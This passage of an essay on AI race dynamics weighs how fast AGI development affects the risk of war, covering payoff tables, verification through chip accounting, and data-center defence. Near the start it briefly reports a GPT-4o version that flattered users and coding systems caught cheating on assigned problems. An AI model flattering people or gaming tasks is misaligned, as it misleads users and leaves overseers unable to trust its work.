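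Brundage argues that if testing had become faster because companies were better at it, they would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people caught coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheating on assigned problems. This evidence is suggestive, but people would probably have found more faults in more capable and more widely used models even if companies had tested them for as long as before.

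Brundage also fears a "flash war," in which automated military systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it with the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down within minutes. A government could increase this danger without deciding to attack, by giving its machines more authority because it thinks its rival's machines are faster.

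A RAND study models haste as a tradeoff between the benefits of moving first and the risks of accelerating. A simple example shows why both sides may hurry even though neither wants the result. Two countries compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, or both hurry, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A country that hurries alone has an 80 percent chance. Each country that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which each would lose 20.

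| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 5 | 0 |
| We hurry | 6 | 1 |

Each figure is the value to "us." Hurrying is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both countries hurry and get 1 each instead of the 5 they could have had. If both believed they would lose 40 in an accident, being careful would be the better choice. The result therefore depends on what leaders believe about the prize and the danger.

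*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) finds a similar problem in the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to go to war to stop the leader. The paper adds that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy.

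In her chapter of the volume, Sarah Kreps considers a long, uncertain approach to AGI more dangerous than a fast one. States that cannot tell how far their rivals have come tend to assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position between 1945 and 1962 and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If countries reached it faster and in view of one another, they would have less time to misjudge each other, and they might use AGI to predict how a rival would interpret a military move.

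Her argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, but a country that is racing has good reason to hide both. She recognizes that China might prefer secrecy for this reason, and suggests that tracking chips and energy use could partly solve the problem. Fearon thinks a short period could be more destabilizing because it makes panic more likely.

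Speed shortens the dangerous period, but it may make each year of it more dangerous. If the risk of war is 1 percent a year for 15 years, the total risk is about 14 percent. Over two years at 10 percent a year, it is 19 percent. If the annual risk over those two years were 5 percent, the total would be just under 10 percent, less than the 14 percent for the longer period, and Kreps would be right. Nobody knows these rates. Powell's theory of preventive war gives a reason to expect the annual risk to rise with speed, since a large and sudden shift in power is the hardest to settle by bargaining.

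Brundage and Kreps also disagree about how much time there is. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He expected them to surpass people in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was probably too early, since Anthropic's engineers were still supervising Claude's research in August 2026. Even so, recent progress seems to fit his forecast better than a wait of 15 to 30 years.

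Companies can also slow down while they compete, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the delay was small compared with the speed-up that METR had estimated. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks of a year, Anthropic's models would have improved almost 1.7 times as fast as before the speed-up, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic also called for a law that would bind its competitors as well as itself, which supports Brundage's view that companies need common rules to slow down for long.

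### How one side's remedy becomes the other's deadline

A country that tries to close its own window of vulnerability can create a window of opportunity for its rival. If the United States is close to AGI, China may think it has only a few months left to sabotage the project. If the United States succeeds in building AGI, American leaders may think they have only a few months to stop China from building it too. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, the risk of attack might be greater in the second period, when the United States has a monopoly to protect.

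Protecting data centers can also give a rival a deadline for attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues considered a state that buries its main AI project deep underground. Construction would take years longer than for an ordinary data center, and the rival would probably notice and know roughly when its chance to attack would end. Soviet leaders could similarly see from American announcements when the MX would arrive. Ordinary defenses that a company installs from the start, such as better network security, create less of a deadline because the rival doesn't have a long period to watch them being built.

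Public plans to bomb data centers may have a similar effect. If Chinese officials believe that a breakthrough would provoke an American strike, they have a reason to conceal their progress and spread their computers among more sites. American analysts would then know less about Chinese AI and might interpret the secrecy as evidence of a dangerous project. They would also find it harder to rule out a surprise breakthrough, which is Stokes's condition.

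An announced slowdown gives a rival less reason to attack because it delays the power shift the rival fears. It also gives the rival a chance to catch up, which is why Amodei wanted Western companies to slow down by no more than their lead. The rival's incentives change if both countries slow down together and each can check that the other is doing so.

### Reducing the reason to strike

Brundage would base verification on advanced chips. Only a few companies make them, large data centers are visible, and a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country uses nearly all its computing power, so that the amount left unaccounted for, or "dark compute," is too small for a secret project.

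Inspections would have to become more precise over time. Suppose a country has 10 million chips and a dangerous project requires a million. Inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of the chips to rule one out. If better methods cut the number of chips required to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed, inspectors would have to account for more than 97.5 percent after one year and about 99.4 percent after two. An agreement based on chips might work for a few years, but its limits would have to be tightened.

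Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume, doubt that traditional arms control would work. Military and civilian AI often use the same systems, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or stay in profitable markets. These measures would help with some military systems, but they might not cover a general model that speeds up AI research, since it could be entirely civilian.

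Brundage suggests rewarding states that comply with safety rules and restricting trade with those that do not. In extreme cases, he would allow a coalition to threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the targeted state would have broken a known rule. The distinction is useful only if that state had accepted the rule and inspectors could prove the violation. Otherwise, its leaders would see the coalition as a group of rivals threatening to bomb their data centers.

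A state can adopt Mueller's remedies without an agreement about the pace of AI. It can protect its facilities so that attacks are unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure a rival by sharing information or technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts most weight on making the United States resilient enough to withstand attacks and counter new AI weapons, however AI develops. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival or abandon its own tests.

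These measures can work against one another. MAIM requires data centers to remain vulnerable, while Mueller's protection would make them hard to attack. Inspectors who know where the chips are can reassure a rival that no secret project exists, but the rival could also use those locations as bombing targets. Governments could reduce that danger by protecting the sites at the same time as they agree to inspections. If they publish the locations first and build the defenses later, a rival's best time to attack would be before the defenses are finished.
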